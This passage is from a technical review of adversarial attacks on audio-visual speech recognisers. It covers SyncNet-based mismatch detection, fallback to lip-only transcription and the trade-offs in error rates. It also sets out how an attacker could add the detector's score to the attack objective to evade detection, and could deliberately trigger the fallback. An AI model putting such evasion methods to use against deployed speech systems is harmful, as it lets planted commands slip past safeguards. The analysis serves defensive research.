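where λ sets how much the attacker cares about agreement. As with the router, the two goals conflict for "rat" but hardly at all for "bat", so an untargeted attacker would still have plenty of look-alike words to choose from.

### Detecting a mismatch

A system could check each clip first and treat suspicious ones differently, instead of adjusting weights. Ma and colleagues built their detector from SyncNet, an existing network that measures whether speech and lip movements are in sync. SyncNet takes each window of five video frames, or a fifth of a second, and computes a distance that reflects how poorly the lips match the sound at offsets of up to a second in either direction. In a genuine clip, the distance is small at the right offset and larger elsewhere. The confidence score is the median distance minus the smallest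 one, and the detector flags clips with low scores.

The researchers reported the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked clip has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For attacks that tried to make the GRID model output an exact sentence, the AUC was as follows:

| Audio limit | AUC with video limit 8 | AUC with video limit 4 |
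|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 512 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 256 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

When an attack only had to get within 50% WER of the chosen sentence, the AUC was lower, between 0.74 and 0.84. On single words from LRW, the AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, and the attacks easiest to detect were not the most harmful. The loudest single-step attack had an AUC of 0.99 but left 10.4% of the words correctly recognized, while the faintest iterative attack had an AUC of 0.77 and left 0.07% correctly recognized.

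The GRID attacks were harder to detect when they were allowed to change the video less, whatever the limit on changes to the audio, so the detector might do even worse against an audio-only attack. But an attacker without access to the video may need to change the sound more, which would be easier to detect. Ma and colleagues' results don't show which effect is stronger.

They also optimized their attacks against the recogniser alone. An attacker who knew about the detector could include its confidence score C in the objective:

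minimize L(f(a + δ, v), y′) − β C(a + δ, v),

where y′ is the chosen sentence and β sets the importance of evading detection. The attacker might not have to give up much, because SyncNet checks timing rather than words. The original speech is still audible in the recording and still in time with the lips. The attacker needs the recogniser to respond to the perturbation and SyncNet to respond to the speech underneath it. A detector that compared the transcript with the mouth shapes would be harder to evade, though still blind to look-alike words.

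### What it costs to fall back on the lips

Once a system has flagged a clip, it can ignore the sound and transcribe the lips alone, without a second recogniser. Hsu and Shi (2022), in *u-HuBERT*, extended AV-HuBERT so that a single model accepts sound, video or both, with zeros in place of whatever is missing. Its WER on LRS3 was 1.2% with both, 1.4% with sound alone and 27.2% with video alone.

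The method relies on modality dropout, which hides the sound or the video at random during training. Without it, a similar model had a lip-only WER of 42.3%. With dropout in both pre-training and fine-tuning, that fell to 29.1%, while the audio-visual WER on clean speech stayed at 1.3%. Dropout during fine-tuning also reduced errors in babble when the model had both inputs, for example from 5.2% to 4.6%. Hsu and Shi suggest that hiding the sound makes the model rely more on the video. But modality dropout does not train the model to handle misleading sound.

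Falling back costs accuracy whenever the detector flags a clean clip by mistake. If it does so for 5% of clean clips, the average clean WER becomes

0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 27.2% = 2.5%,

about twice the original figure. Each further percentage point of false alarms adds 0.26 points. Yang and colleagues' odd-one-out network failed to recognise a third of clean kitchen clips as clean. If a speech system ignored the sound that often, its clean WER would be nearly 10%.

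This calculation assumes, probably optimistically, that false alarms are unrelated to how long a clip is or how hard it is to transcribe. A blurred or sideways view of the mouth could both lower the synchronisation score and make the lips harder to read. If the lip-only WER on the wrongly flagged clips were 60%, the average would be 4.1% instead of 2.5%.

The benefit depends on how many attacked clips the detector catches at the same setting. AUC alone doesn't determine this, but it gives a rough estimate if the scores of clean and attacked clips follow bell curves of equal width. I also assume that an undetected attack produces a WER of 90%.

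| AUC | Attacked clips caught at 5% false alarms | Average WER on attacked clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 23% | 76% |
| 0.83 | 38% | 66% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 54% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 30% |

Even at the top of the range that Ma and colleagues found on GRID, more than two in five attacks would go undetected. With an AUC of 0.90, the fallback would lower WER by about 36 points on each attacked clip and raise it by 1.3 points on each clean one, so it would lower the overall WER only if attackers had altered at least 3 or 4% of all clips. Operators worried about even a single planted command may still accept the extra errors on clean clips.

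Perfect detection would not bring the WER below that of lip reading alone. For this model, that is about 27% on LRS3, but lip-only error rates are much higher on most other recordings. On those recordings, a transcript from moderately damaged sound could easily be more accurate than one from lip reading.

An attacker who only wants errors can also exploit the fallback by setting off the detector deliberately. A perturbation that makes the sound and lips seem out of sync will cause the system to discard sound that the recogniser might have transcribed correctly. The fallback is more useful against an attacker who wants a particular sentence, because setting off the detector removes the sound that carries it. For voice commands, the system could refuse to act on a flagged clip and ask the speaker to repeat it, instead of relying on an inaccurate lip-only transcript.
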